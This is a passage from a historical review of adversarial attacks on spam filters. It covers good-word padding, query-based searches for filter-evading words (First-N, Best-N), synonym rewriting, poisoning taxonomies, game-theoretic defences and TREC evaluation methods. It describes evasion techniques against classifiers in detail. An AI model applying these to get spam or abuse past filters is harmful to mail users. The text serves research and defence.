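Choosing words by frequency ratio worked much better. The spammer divides a word's frequency in ordinary English by its frequency in spam and picks the words with the highest ratios. For example, a word that occurs 40 times per million words in news articles and twice per million in spam has a ratio of 20, while "the" has a ratio near 1. Spam is easy to collect, and Lowd and Meek used a month of it from a public archive. The calculation closely resembles the one that sets naive Bayes weights, except that it uses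 public text in place of the private ham.

With the best source of words for each filter, the median spam needed 112 extra words to pass naive Bayes and 149 to pass the maximum entropy filter. But a spammer without feedback would not know which source was best. Reuters articles were the best source against naive Bayes and the worst against maximum entropy, where they required 735 words. The reverse was true of Usenet messages, though no source required more than 257 words against naive Bayes. The Reuters articles were 17 years old, but their words could still get spam past a filter trained on Hotmail users' mail from 2004.

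### Finding the boundary with test messages

An active attacker can do better if the test messages are informative. Graham-Cumming had added random groups of words to an ordinary spam. If the filter blocks nearly every copy, as it did in his passive test, the spammer learns very little from most of them. Lowd and Meek avoided this by first finding a message so close to the threshold that one word could change the result.

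Their method starts with a spam that the filter blocks and a legitimate message that it delivers. The attacker changes the legitimate message one word at a time, first removing its words and then adding words from the spam, and tests each version until the filter blocks one. That version and the one before it differ by a single word, with one just above the filter's threshold and the other just below it.

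In the First-N search, the attacker takes the version of the message just above the threshold and adds one dictionary word. If the filter delivers the result, the word must have a negative weight, so the attacker adds it to the list of good words. The attacker then removes the word from the message and tries the next one, stopping once the list contains N words.

First-N finds good words without ranking them. Best-N looks for the N strongest by testing them against spammy words. The attacker collects spammy words by adding words to the message just below the threshold and noting which ones get it blocked. The attacker then adds one spammy word to the barely blocked message and tries each good word in turn. The good words that still get the message through outweigh the spammy word and are stronger than those that fail. If more than N pass, the attacker discards the weaker ones and repeats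 the test with another spammy word. If fewer than N pass, they all go on the final list, and the search continues among the rest. It ends when the list is full or when ten spammy words in a row have failed to narrow the choice.

The table shows how many added words it took to get half the blocked spam past the filter, and how many test messages it took to find those words.

| How the spammer chose the words | Naive Bayes: words | Naive Bayes: tests | Maximum entropy: words | Maximum entropy: tests |
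|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency ratio, best source | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| First-N | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Best-N | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

Adding nine words got half of the blocked spam past the more accurate filter. To reduce this weakness, Lowd and Meek retrained the filter with a stronger penalty on large weights. The attacks then needed 60% to 100% more words and up to three times as many tests, but the filter remained easier to beat than naive Bayes.

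### What a test message is worth

The tests are worth sending only if enough spams will use the word list. Suppose that sending one test message and checking what happened to it costs a spammer as much as sending 1,000 extra words of padding. Against naive Bayes, First-N needs 3,083 tests and saves 53 words per message compared with the best passive list, so it recovers the cost of its tests after about 58,000 spams. Best-N saves another 30 words per message but needs almost 59,000 more tests, and recovering that additional cost takes about 2 million spams. Against the maximum entropy filter, the corresponding figures are about 33,000 and 5.9 million spams.

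In Lowd and Meek's example, a spammer who wanted to get 10 million messages past a filter could reasonably send 100,000 test messages, but if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 might be too many. An active attack also requires an account behind the target filter. The spammer can open one if the target is a webmail service that uses the same filter for everybody.

Graham-Cumming wrote that denying spammers any feedback easily defeats an active attack. This means blocking web bugs and stopping the receiving server from revealing which messages it rejects as spam. It works when the spammer can only send mail to other people, but a spammer with an account on the service can check their own inbox to see which messages get through. Lowd and Meek also considered having the filter give inconsistent answers, but rejected the idea because an attacker could repeat each test and average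 the results, and the deliberate mistakes would hurt legitimate users.

### Retraining the filter

A filter could also look for lists of unrelated words, but Lowd and Meek thought spammers would easily get round this by copying web paragraphs rich in good words or using a language model to build sentences from such words. Frequent retraining was the only defence they found effective.

To test it, they split their 10,000 test messages into two halves. In the first half, they added random words from a list of 1,000 good ones to each spam until it got through. If 100 words were not enough, they left the spam unchanged. They then retrained the filters on the original mail plus this half, copying the new messages several times so that they would have some influence alongside the 500,000 old ones. They used the second half to measure how well the retrained filters handled the same kind of padding.

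Before retraining, naive Bayes blocked 63% less spam when the spam was padded with words from the First-N list, and maximum entropy blocked 99.8% less. With the Best-N list, they blocked 87% and 99.9% less. After retraining, the filters blocked between 0.15% less and 1.4% more spam than they had before the attack. The good words no longer helped spam get through because they now appeared in plenty of spam.

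These results are probably slightly optimistic because Lowd and Meek chose the number of copies that performed best on the test mail. More importantly, their simulated spammer kept using the old list, while a real one could send a few thousand tests to the retrained filter and find new words. The defence therefore works only if the filter learns faster than the spammer, which Lowd and Meek said they assumed and hoped it would. They also did not report what happened to legitimate messages that contained the former good words.

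### One word repeated a thousand times

*Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (Guillion and Graham-Cumming, 2006) showed that a spammer could attack POPFile without a word list, by repeating one nearly neutral word. The attack relied on two features of the filter. POPFile counted every occurrence of a word, whereas SpamBayes counts a word only once per message. POPFile also used every token except those on a list of very common words, instead of only the most telling ones.

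They took a pharmacy spam that POPFile classified correctly, with odds of about 5,800 to 1 that it was spam, and added the word "one" 1,000 times. In that user's mail, "one" was very slight evidence of ham, with a probability of 0.536 against 0.464 for spam. Each occurrence multiplied the odds in favour of ham by 1.153, so 1,000 occurrences multiplied them by about 10⁶². POPFile now gave the message a spam probability of 5.9 × 10⁻⁵⁹. By the same arithmetic, about 61 copies of the word would have made the odds even.

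Guillion and Graham-Cumming examined the word counts of several long-time POPFile users and found that between 50% and 80% of the 100 most common words were likelier to appear in ham than in spam. They concluded that a spammer who picked one at random would succeed that often, whereas users reported that POPFile normally missed less than 1% of spam. Simple remedies were to ignore more common words, ignore nearly neutral words, or limit how many times one word counts in a message. The attack exposed a flaw in POPFile's counting and would not have worked on SpamBayes.

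### Replacing words with synonyms

A block of unrelated padding words can itself reveal a message as spam. Spammers can avoid this by replacing suspicious words with innocent synonyms instead. In 2003, Graham thought rewriting was the only trick likely to succeed, but he expected it to be too much work for spammers because automating it "would take AI".

In 2007 Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues at the Technical University of Vienna automated a crude form of rewriting in *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters*. They trained SpamAssassin's Bayesian component on public mail and used it to find suspicious words. Their program then looked up synonyms in WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning, and replaced the suspicious words with synonyms that had a lower spam probability.

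They tried this on 100 spams from May 2007. The number that got through rose from 25 to 56 with DSPAM, a filter that relies mainly on Bayesian scoring, from 25 to 32 with SpamAssassin, and from 15 to 23 with Gmail. They had removed all the headers except the subject line, which helps explain why the filters missed so many of the unmodified messages.

SpamAssassin was less affected because it also checked web addresses against lists of known spam sites. Some messages received more than 10 points for a single address, when 5 were enough to block them. But its Bayesian component was badly affected. The share of messages it gave its highest spam score fell from 30% to 2%, and the share it gave its lowest score rose from 10% to 25%.

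The rewriting was often clumsy. The program replaced "link" with "nexus" and "go" with "locomote", and it changed "weight loss results" in a diet advertisement to "weight passing results". WordNet also has no synonym for "Viagra". Karlberger and colleagues suggested generating several versions and having a person choose the readable ones, which would return some of the work to the spammer.

### Scoring the parts of a message separately

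Good-word attacks succeed because a filter adds all the evidence together, so innocent words can cancel out guilty ones. Graham had suggested in August 2003 that a filter might check whether the spammy words in a message all occurred close together. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, developed a related defence. They divided each message into parts and classified it as spam if any part was spam. In their model, the probability that a message is ham is the product of the probabilities for its parts:

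P(message is ham) = Π P(part j is ham)

Their most successful version divided the words of a message into spammy, neutral and innocent groups, regardless of where they appeared in the message. If these groups have probabilities of 0.05, 0.6 and 0.99 of being ham, the message's probability is their product, about 0.03. Adding hundreds of good words might raise the innocent group from 0.99 to 0.9999, but the product would still be about 0.03, because the good words cannot change the spammy group's score.

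They tested this on 36,674 messages from the 2006 TREC collection, which they split into portions in date order, training the filters on each portion and testing them on the next. They padded half of the spam in each test portion with up to 500 words from a list of 1,000 good words. The table gives the share of spam that each filter caught when 90% of the messages it blocked were spam.

| Filter | No padding | 500 good words in half the spam |
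|---|---|---|
| Three word groups | 96.3% | 92.7% |
| Message cut into two halves | 97.2% | 67.3% |
| Logistic regression | 98.6% | 56.7% |
| Support vector machine | 98.4% | 53.1% |
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 50.0% |

Only half of the spam contained padding, so a filter that caught nearly all of the unpadded spam and none of the padded spam would score about 49%. Naive Bayes was thus almost useless against padded spam, while the filter with three word groups caught roughly 89% of it, assuming that it caught unpadded spam at its usual rate. But when there was no attack, the filter with three word groups missed 3.7% of spam, compared with 1.4% for logistic regression. Splitting messages into two halves worked less well, and a spammer could defeat it by scattering good words through the text, which lowered the share of spam caught to 50.6%.

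Jorgensen and colleagues also tested a spammer who knew exactly which good words each filter used and added all of them to every spam. The filter with three word groups then caught 74.3% of spam, and 23% of what it blocked was ham. Logistic regression caught 5.7%. The researchers considered all the filters effectively defeated in this case, though they did not think a real spammer could know so much.

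The PPM filter, which was based on data compression, was also vulnerable to padding. It seemed fairly resistant at first, but it examined only the first 2,500 bytes of each message, and the padding came at the end. When Jorgensen and colleagues let it process 10,000 bytes, the share of spam it caught fell to 62.7%.

Retraining worked in these tests too. Once the training set included spam padded with 30 good words per message, padding made new spam easier to catch. But the padding in the training spam and the new spam came from the same list, and Jorgensen and colleagues stressed that the defence would fail against a spammer who used different words. Their own method did not need examples of padded spam.

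### How personal the useful words were

Graham's argument was wrong for filters that serve many people. By adding innocent words from old news articles, a spammer could get half of the blocked spam past the Hotmail volunteers' filter without sending any test messages.

His argument holds up better for filters trained on one person's mail, though he overstated it when he wrote that spammers had no way to find the right words. In February 2004 Skip Montanaro, a Python programmer, suggested that Graham-Cumming could have avoided sending 10,000 messages by taking words from his own public web pages and mailing-list posts. A program that collects email addresses from the web could also save the words near them. Graham-Cumming (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, replied that he had tried this. About 40% of the uncommon words he found near his address online were "pure ham" to his filter.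 The method was less effective than sending test messages, but he considered it practical. He had an unusually large public presence, and a spammer would have found much less text to draw on for most recipients.

Another participant in the *spam classification breaker* discussion described an even simpler trick: sending the spam as a reply to something the victim had posted on a public mailing list, with the original text included so that the victim's own words served as padding. He had seen this in real spam only very rarely, and thought it too expensive compared with sending one identical message to millions of people.

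The stronger part of Graham's case is therefore the effort that personal filters demand of spammers. A word list that beats a shared filter can be used in millions of messages, whereas a list made for a personal filter gets spam into only one inbox. None of these studies tested frequency-ratio words on a large group of filters that individuals had each trained on their own mail, so they did not measure how well personal training protected against general padding that took little effort to produce.

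## The first theories of classifying against an adversary, 2004 to 2006

Most methods for training a classifier assume that future examples will come from the same distribution as the training examples. For a spam filter, this means next month's mail should contain much the same words, at much the same rates, as the mail users have already labelled. Spammers broke this assumption by choosing words based on what filters had learned.

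Researchers already had methods for "concept drift", in which data changes over time. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues at the University of Washington pointed out in *Adversarial Classification* (2004) that these methods do not allow for data that changes because of the classifier. If mortgage spam becomes more common when interest rates fall, a filter can catch up by retraining on recent mail. But if spammers add "Berkshire" because a filter treats the word as a sign of legitimate mail, retraining gives them a reason to look for another word. Dalvi and his colleagues wanted a filter that predicted the spammer's response.

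### Filtering as a game with costs

Their model is a game between a classifier and an adversary. In the spam experiments, the classifier gained 1 point for each correct decision and lost 1 for each missed spam. It lost 10, 100 or 1,000 points for blocking a legitimate message. The adversary gained 20 points for each spam that got through and lost points for every change to it. The points lost for changes can represent lost sales as well as effort, since a spammer will not alter a message so much that it no longer sells the product.

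Against naive Bayes, the spammer has to close the gap between a message's total weight and the threshold as cheaply as possible:

minimize Σ (cost of each change), subject to Σ (reduction in score from each change) ≥ gap

Dalvi and colleagues called the solution the "minimum cost camouflage". The spammer uses it if it costs less than the 20 points at stake, and otherwise sends the original message.

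Suppose a spam scores 6 above the threshold. The filter gives "meeting" and "regards" weights of −3 each, "Tuesday", "thanks" and "attached" −2 each, and "though" and "quite" −1 each. If the spammer can only add words, and all words are equally hard to add, the easiest camouflage is "meeting" and "regards", which together lower the score by 6. When some words are harder to add than others, the calculation becomes a form of the knapsack problem, which can take impractically long to solve exactly. Dalvi and colleagues made it manageable by rounding the weights.

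### Anticipating the camouflage

The filter can make the same calculation. Because the spammer does not alter legitimate mail, the only probability that needs adjusting is that of finding a message x′ among spam:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam) + I(x′) P(x′ | spam)

The sum covers every original spam x that the spammer would turn into x′. I(x′) is 1 if the spammer would send x′ unchanged, either because it already passes or because disguising it costs too much, and 0 otherwise.

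Suppose one pitch makes up 1 in 1,000 spams. Naive Bayes estimates that the same pitch with "meeting" and "regards" added makes up 1 in 1,000,000 spams and 1 in 100,000 ham messages, so the padded version seems ten times as common in ham as in spam. But if the spammer pads every copy, the padded version will make up about 1 in 1,000 spams. That makes it 100 times as common in spam as in ham, so the adjusted filter blocks it.

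Dalvi and colleagues tested the method on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams. They simulated spammers who could add up to 20 words, add up to 200 characters, or replace up to 20 words with synonyms from WordNet. The table shows how many of the 481 spams each filter missed.

| Spammer's method | Ordinary filter, penalty 10 | Adjusted filter, penalty 10 | Ordinary filter, penalty 1,000 | Adjusted filter, penalty 1,000 |
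|---|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 94 | not reported | 165 | not reported |
| Added words | 481 | 93 | 481 | 164 |
| Added characters | 477 | 94 | 477 | 165 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 | 414 | 229 |

Added words got every spam past the ordinary filter, but the adjusted filter did as well against this attack as the ordinary filter had done with no attack. The adjusted filter blocked only one legitimate message, in the synonym test with the lowest penalty, while the ordinary filter blocked one or two. Dalvi and colleagues explained that a spammer would rarely send a spam unaltered, so a message that looked like undisguised spam was more likely to be legitimate.

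Under that reasoning, if a spam could easily be camouflaged but its sender leaves it unchanged, the formula gives the message a probability of zero among spam, and the filter delivers it. A spammer who did not bother with camouflage would therefore do better than one who used it. The published results do not cover this case, although Dalvi and colleagues listed games against several adversaries at once as future work.

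### What each side knows

In the model, the spammer knows the filter's weights and costs but not that the filter has adjusted for camouflage. Dalvi and colleagues conceded that neither side would likely know the other's exact costs, though they thought rough guesses were plausible. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic, because attackers have to learn about a classifier by observing it and experimenting.

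It is just as important that the spammer not know about the adjustment. A spammer who discovered it could send undisguised spam, and the filter would then need another adjustment. Dalvi and colleagues did not solve this longer game. They proved that a stable pair of strategies always exists in a simple version where every possible change carries the same penalty, but finding one for a realistic filter would generally take too much computation.

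They did simulate repeated rounds with a simpler spammer, who treated the filter as naive Bayes each time and could only add words. The adjusted filter outperformed ordinary naive Bayes in every round, but its results alternated between two levels. Once the spammer had used the best innocent words, the next model learned that they were common in spam, so the spammer dropped them. The words became rare in spam again, and the following model treated them as innocent. This cycle arose partly because the simulation trained each new model only on the latest round of mail. A filter also trained on older mail would take longer to treat the words as innocent again.

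### Finding a cheap disguise by testing

Lowd and Meek removed the assumption that the attacker knows the weights. As in their good-word study, the attacker starts with one blocked and one delivered message and can test others. The attacker also has an ideal message xᵃ, such as the most persuasive version of a sales pitch. The cost of sending a different message x is

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

where xᵢ is the value of feature i and aᵢ is the cost of changing it by one unit. The task is to find a message that the filter delivers and whose cost is at most k times the lowest possible. The number of tests must grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, which rules out trying every combination of words. The attacker does not have to reconstruct the whole filter.

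Some filters resist this attack. If a filter would deliver only two possible messages and the attacker already has the higher-cost one, the attacker may need a lucky guess or an exhaustive search to find the other. Linear filters, which add up weights as naive Bayes does, are much easier to attack. When features can take any numerical value, the attacker can get as close to the lowest cost as they like, because the lowest-cost disguise changes only the feature with the largest weight relative to the cost of changing it.

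Words are harder because each is either present or absent. Even deciding whether one particular word can ever change the filter's verdict is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. Yet Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker can always find a disguise that costs no more than twice the minimum, provided that every word costs the same to change. The attacker starts with the delivered message and repeatedly tries two operations:

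1. Undo any single change from the ideal message that is not needed to get past the filter.
2. Replace two changes with one different change, if the filter still delivers the result.

For example, suppose the spammer's pitch passes the small filter described earlier when "Tuesday", "thanks", "though" and "quite" are added. Their weights total −6, just enough to pass, so the spammer cannot remove any of them. Replacing "though" and "quite" with "attached" leaves three added words, each with a weight of −2. No further replacement works, because swapping two of these words for "meeting" or "regards" would leave a total of only −5. The search therefore stops at three words. It would have reached the minimum of two if the spammer had instead replaced "Tuesday" and "though" with "meeting", and then "thanks" and "quite" with "regards".

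When the search stops, the message has at most twice the minimum number of changes. If a disguise with fewer than half as many changes existed, one of its changes would do at least as much to get the message past the filter as some pair of the current changes, and the spammer could still replace that pair with it.

Lowd and Meek tried the method on the two Hotmail filters from their study of good-word attacks. They used three lists of words that the spammer could change, and ran the method 1,000 times for each combination of filter and list. The table gives the median numbers of words changed and test messages used.

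| Words available to the spammer | Naive Bayes: changes | Naive Bayes: tests | Maximum entropy: changes | Maximum entropy: tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 261,000 | 10 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 most common words | 34 | 25,000 | 12 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 random words | 31 | 23,000 | 12 | 9,000 |

More than half of the disguises changed at most 17% more words than the minimum needed, and none changed over 50% more. These figures exclude the 16.3% of naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of maximum entropy runs in which the search never found a word that changed the filter's classification. Lowd and Meek thought that a real attacker could usually succeed in those cases by starting from a different pair of messages.

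Keeping a linear filter's weights secret therefore gives limited protection if spammers can test it freely. But the new algorithm needs many tests to disguise a single spam, while the First-N search in Lowd and Meek's good-word study found reusable words with only a few thousand. Lowd and Meek designed the new algorithm to be easy to analyse, not to use few test messages. They also left open whether what a spammer learned would still be useful after the filter retrained, which could easily happen before the spammer had sent 261,000 tests.

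### Classifying the attacks

Neither theory let the attacker influence the training data. Dalvi and colleagues explicitly assumed that it was untouched. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, brought training attacks and evasion into one classification. These researchers, at the University of California, Berkeley, mainly used network intrusion detection as their example, but the classification also fits spam filtering. It describes an attack in three ways:

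- **Influence:** a causative attack is poisoning, while an exploratory attack, such as evasion, leaves training alone.
- **Security violation:** an integrity attack causes false negatives, while an availability attack causes so many errors, usually false positives, that the system becomes unusable.
- **Specificity:** a targeted attack concerns one input or a small group, while an indiscriminate attack has a wide choice of inputs. The authors treated this as a continuous scale.

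Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, added spam examples. The table below follows them closely.

| Attack | Getting spam delivered | Getting ham blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | Send harmless mail containing the words of one planned spam | Send spam containing the words of one expected message (focused attack) |
| Causative, indiscriminate | Do the same for a spam with many possible versions, any of which will do | Send spam containing a very large vocabulary (dictionary attack) |
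| Exploratory, targeted | Disguise or pad one chosen spam | No clear example |
| Exploratory, indiscriminate | Alter many different spams and use whichever get through | No clear example |

The 2010 paper illustrated the first kind of attack by rearranging "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that ignores word order cannot distinguish the two messages, so training it on the second as ham would make it more likely to deliver the first.

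As an exploratory availability attack, the same paper suggested forging the victim's address on a spam campaign, so that bounced messages and angry replies flood the victim's inbox. This makes mail hard to use even if the filter misclassifies nothing. Barreno and colleagues suspected that such attacks on learning systems were rare because an attacker with no influence over training had easier ways to disrupt a service. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) reported that known attacks by spammers tended to be exploratory attempts to get spam delivered.

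The 2006 paper also calculated how many points an attacker would need for a causative attack on a very simple detector. This detector accepts any event within a fixed distance of the average of its past data, and retrains on whatever it accepts. An attacker can pull the average toward a forbidden event by repeatedly adding points at the edge of the accepted region. If the detector starts with N ordinary examples, moving its centre by D times the fixed distance takes at least N(eᴰ − 1) attack points. With 1,000 examples, that is about 1,718 points for D = 1 and 6,389 for D = 2. The calculation assumes that the attacker supplies all the new data. If ordinary events arrived at the same time, the attacker would normally need more points.

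### Whether spam came first

In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2018) dated the first seminal work on adversarial machine learning to 2004 and credited two spam papers, one by Dalvi's group and one by Lowd and Meek. They were correcting the common belief that the field began in 2014, after researchers fooled neural networks with slightly altered images. But several kinds of earlier work could also be considered the start of the field.

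The oldest is theoretical. Kearns and Li (1988) studied learning from examples that an adversary had partly corrupted, and published a fuller version in 1993. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, the adversary has unlimited computing power and knows everything the learning program has done so far. If a program must be wrong no more than a fraction ε of the time, it cannot generally succeed once the adversary controls a share β of the training examples such that

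β ≥ ε / (1 + ε)

To see why, take two possible rules that disagree on a fraction ε of cases. Genuine examples of those cases make up (1 − β)ε of the training data. If the adversary adds the same number with the opposite labels, the program cannot tell from the data which rule is right. Setting β equal to (1 − β)ε gives the limit. A program that must be 99% accurate therefore cannot generally tolerate an adversary who controls 1% of its training data.

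Barreno and colleagues called this the earliest theoretical work they knew of on learning in the presence of an adversary. It appeared 16 years before the spam papers, but it is a worst-case theory of bad training data. Its adversary has no costs and does not disguise new messages to get them past a trained classifier.

Fake fingerprints are a weaker candidate. Matsumoto, Matsumoto and colleagues (2002) tested fingerprint readers with artificial fingers in *Impact of Artificial "Gummy" Fingers on Fingerprint Systems*. A news story circulated by Information Security News that year reported that gelatin fingers made from about $10 of ingredients had defeated 11 commercial readers. The fake fingers evaded a pattern-recognition system, but unlike a spam filter, a reader that compares a finger with a stored print does not need to learn a general rule from labelled examples.

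Intrusion detection provides a closer precedent. In 2002, two years before *Adversarial Classification*, two groups independently attacked detectors that learned which sequences of operating-system calls were normal. Tan's group rewrote attacks on two standard programs so that no abnormal sequence fitted within the short window the detector examined. Wagner and Soto developed a general method for checking whether an attack could imitate normal behaviour. Barreno and colleagues put Tan's attack in the same category as disguised spam.

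Graham-Cumming presented his attack on POPFile in January 2004, seven months before Dalvi and colleagues presented their theory. Other real offenders had adapted to detection before spammers did. Dalvi and colleagues noted that fraudsters learn to avoid behaviour that has given them away, citing a 1997 paper on fraud detection.

The strongest case for calling spam "first" is in the theory of classifying against an opponent who responds to the classifier. Dalvi and colleagues knew of no earlier systematic approach to the problem. Their model gave both sides costs and let each respond to the other. Lowd and Meek then counted the tests an attacker would need, instead of assuming what the attacker already knew. The earlier work cited here contained parts of this theory, but no general account of how a classifier should respond to an opponent who weighs the cost of evading it.

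## Testing filters on mail in the order it arrived, 2005 to 2008

The theories of 2004 and 2005 described how spammers might adapt, but developers also needed a fair way to measure how well a filter kept up with real mail. Researchers usually test a classifier by cross-validation. They shuffle the labelled examples, divide them into, say, ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once. This works well when the examples all come from one unchanging source, but with email it lets a filter learn from messages that arrived after the ones it has to classify.

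Suppose 300 spams advertising "acai" berries arrive, and the word has never occurred in the user's mail before. In a shuffled test with ten parts, the filter trains on about 270 of these spams before it classifies the other 30, so the SpamBayes formula gives "acai" a score of 0.998. If the filter classified the mail in the order it arrived, the word would score a neutral 0.5 in the first spam. If the user marked each spam immediately, the score would rise to 0.75 after one message and 0.95 after ten. If all 300 arrived overnight, before the user could mark any, the word would still score 0.5 in the last one.

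Shuffling can hide false positives in the same way. Someone who starts a new job in June receives mail full of names and terms that are new to the filter. In a shuffled test the filter has already learned them from July's mail, but in real use it has to classify the first messages without that training.

A time-ordered evaluation avoids this by testing a filter on messages in the order they arrived and letting it learn only from earlier ones. Sahami and colleagues did this in 1998 with a single split between older and newer mail. In *Online supervised spam filter evaluation* (2007), Cormack and Lynam instead updated the filter after every message. They ran eleven variants of six open-source filters on 49,086 messages that one person received between August 2003 and March 2004.

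### The TREC Spam Track

Gordon Cormack and Thomas Lynam, of the University of Waterloo in Canada, brought this method to TREC, the evaluation conference run by NIST. Its Spam Track ran from 2005 to 2007. A free toolkit put every filter through the same loop:

1. The toolkit gives the filter the next message.
2. The filter classifies it as spam or ham and gives it a score for how likely it is to be spam.
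3. The toolkit records both answers and tells the filter the correct label.
4. The filter learns from the label, and the toolkit moves on to the next message.

The filters received no separate training set. Cormack and Lynam found in *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview* that this did the filters little harm, because their error rates settled quickly.

Few people will publish their own mail, so the organizers used private collections as well as public ones. Developers submitted their programs, and the owners of the private mail ran them. The developers received the public collection only after they had submitted, and had to run the same programs on it. In 2005 the track tested 53 filters. Twelve participating groups submitted 44 of them, and the rest were versions of well-known free programs.

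| Collection, 2005 | Ham | Spam | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 39,399 | 52,790 | 92,189 |
| Mr. X | 9,038 | 40,048 | 49,086 |
| S. B. | 6,231 | 775 | 7,006 |
| T. M. | 150,685 | 19,516 | 170,201 |

The rules prohibited filters from using the network, to protect privacy and make the results repeatable. A filter could not, for example, look up a web address in a list of known spam sites, although such lists had done much to protect SpamAssassin in the synonym experiment. The track therefore measured how well filters could learn from the messages alone.

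### Building the public collection from Enron mail

The ham in the public collection came from the American energy company Enron. During an investigation, a federal regulator had released more than a million messages and files from about 150 employees. Cormack and Lynam kept the 43,000 emails with at least one "Received" line, a sign that their headers were more or less complete.

Only about 5% of the Enron messages were spam, so the researchers added roughly 50,000 spams collected in 2005. They changed the headers to make this spam appear to have reached Enron between the summers of 2001 and 2002, and replaced the real recipients' names with those of Enron employees. They then ran SpamAssassin and Bogofilter on the mail, searched the filters' word lists for clues accidentally left by these changes, and removed the handful they found, such as incorrect daylight saving times.

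The timing of the spam relative to the ham was therefore artificial, and the spam was about three years newer. Cormack and Lynam had expected this to distort the results badly. But in a preliminary analysis, results on the public collection differed from those on the private ones no more than the private ones differed from each other. The 2007 public collection avoided the problem by using all 75,419 messages that one server received between 8 April and 6 July of that year. Many of the server's accounts were disused or existed only to attract spam, though, according to *The Sixteenth Text Retrieval Conference* (eds. Voorhees and Buckland, 2008).

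### How reliable were the labels?

Cormack and Lynam could not ask the Enron employees which messages they had wanted, so they used SpamAssassin's classifications as the initial labels. They then ran several filters in turn and had a person check every message on which a filter disagreed with the current label. Some betting pools, stock tips and religious mailings looked like spam at first, but the checkers decided they were ham after looking at other mail from the same senders.

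This procedure cannot find a wrong label if every filter's output matches it. Any such errors would slightly favour SpamAssassin, Bogofilter and CRM114, which were used to help label the mail and then tested on it.

Even labels provided by the recipient needed checking. Mr. X had used SpamAssassin on his private mail and reported the mistakes he noticed, but 421 spams were still labelled as ham. Scored against those labels, a perfect filter would have appeared to block 4.5% of his ham. Cormack and Lynam calculated that these errors would have inflated the false positive rates of the best filters more than tenfold.

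John Graham-Cumming launched a website in April 2006 to check the public labels (Graham-Cumming 2006, *SpamOrHam*). Visitors looked at randomly chosen messages, both as raw text and as they appeared in Microsoft Outlook, and voted "spam", "ham" or "not sure". After about 207,000 votes on 81,013 messages, visitors agreed with the official label on 92.0% of the messages. Another 3.7% had votes that cancelled out, and 2.3% had a single vote against the label. The remaining 1,618 messages (2.0%) had votes from several people that, overall, contradicted the label.

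Some of these votes exposed real errors, such as a message to an alumni mailing list that the collection had labelled spam. But voters also marked legitimate electronic greeting cards and US Airways marketing as spam, and many marked a fraudulent PayPal message as legitimate. Graham-Cumming concluded that people might misclassify up to 2% of mail, and that a test showing one filter to be 99.2% accurate and another 98.5% could not establish which was better unless the error in the labels was known.

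He was right to be cautious about small differences, but the 2% figure comes from strangers voting on other people's mail, so it doesn't estimate errors in the official labels, which people had checked repeatedly with the help of filters and searches. Random label errors would also lower the measured accuracy of two good filters by about the same amount, so their ranking might well stay the same.

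### Measuring two kinds of error

The track reported each filter's ham misclassification rate, the share of ham it blocked, and its spam misclassification rate, the share of spam it missed. It did not report overall accuracy, because that would treat blocking a legitimate message as no worse than missing a spam. A filter from the Jozef Stefan Institute in Slovenia used PPM, one of the compression methods of Bratko and colleagues. On the public mail, it blocked 0.23% of ham (about 90 messages) and missed 0.95% of spam (about 500 messages).

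To combine the two rates, the track used a logistic average:

lam = logit⁻¹ [(logit(hm) + logit(sm)) / 2], where logit(x) = ln [x / (1 − x)]

Here hm and sm are the two misclassification rates. The formula converts each rate to odds, takes their geometric mean, and converts the result back to a rate. For the PPM filter, the odds are 0.00231 and 0.00959. Their geometric mean is 0.00470, which gives a logistic average of 0.47%.

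A filter can get a good logistic average by making one of its two error rates extremely low. Bogofilter had the best logistic average on the public mail, 0.30%, because it blocked only about 0.01% of ham. But it missed 10.47% of the spam, which many users would not have considered good.

Much of this difference depends on where each developer set the threshold. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve removes the effect of that choice by plotting the two error rates at every threshold. The area above the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen ham message gets a more spam-like score than a randomly chosen spam. Suppose three spams score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four ham messages score 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The ham scores higher in only one of the 12 possible pairs, so the area is 1/12, or 8.3%. The PPM filter's area was 0.019%, or about one pair in 5,300.

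The table gives this ranking error for some of the filters tested in 2005.

| Filter | Public | Mr. X | S. B. | T. M. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPM compression | 0.019% | 0.069% | 0.285% | 0.135% |
| CRM114 | 0.122% | 0.051% | 1.888% | 0.166% |
| SpamBayes | 0.164% | 0.138% | 1.892% | 0.294% |
| Bogofilter | 0.048% | 0.045% | 1.426% | 0.792% |
| SpamAssassin, learning part only | 0.059% | 0.097% | 1.620% | 0.736% |

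The PPM filter had the lowest ranking error of all entries when the organizers combined the four collections. Ranking error covers all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use, so the track also reported how much spam each filter missed when it blocked 0.1% of ham. CRM114 missed the least, 3.46%, and PPM missed 3.78%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The S. B. mail was much harder for all the filters. PPM missed 11.74% of the spam in that collection at its own threshold.

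Cormack and Lynam concluded that content-based filters could be quite effective but were "not a panacea". They thought the results cast doubt both on public claims that Bayesian filters worked almost perfectly and on claims that such filters did not work.

### When feedback came late

Users read their mail in batches, so a filter may have to classify hundreds of messages before it learns about its mistakes. Cormack's *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview* described a new test that delayed each label by a random number of messages, averaging 500 to 1,000 depending on the collection, to represent several days of mail. The table compares ranking errors with immediate and delayed labels on a new public English collection and on Mr. X's mail from October 2005 to April 2006.

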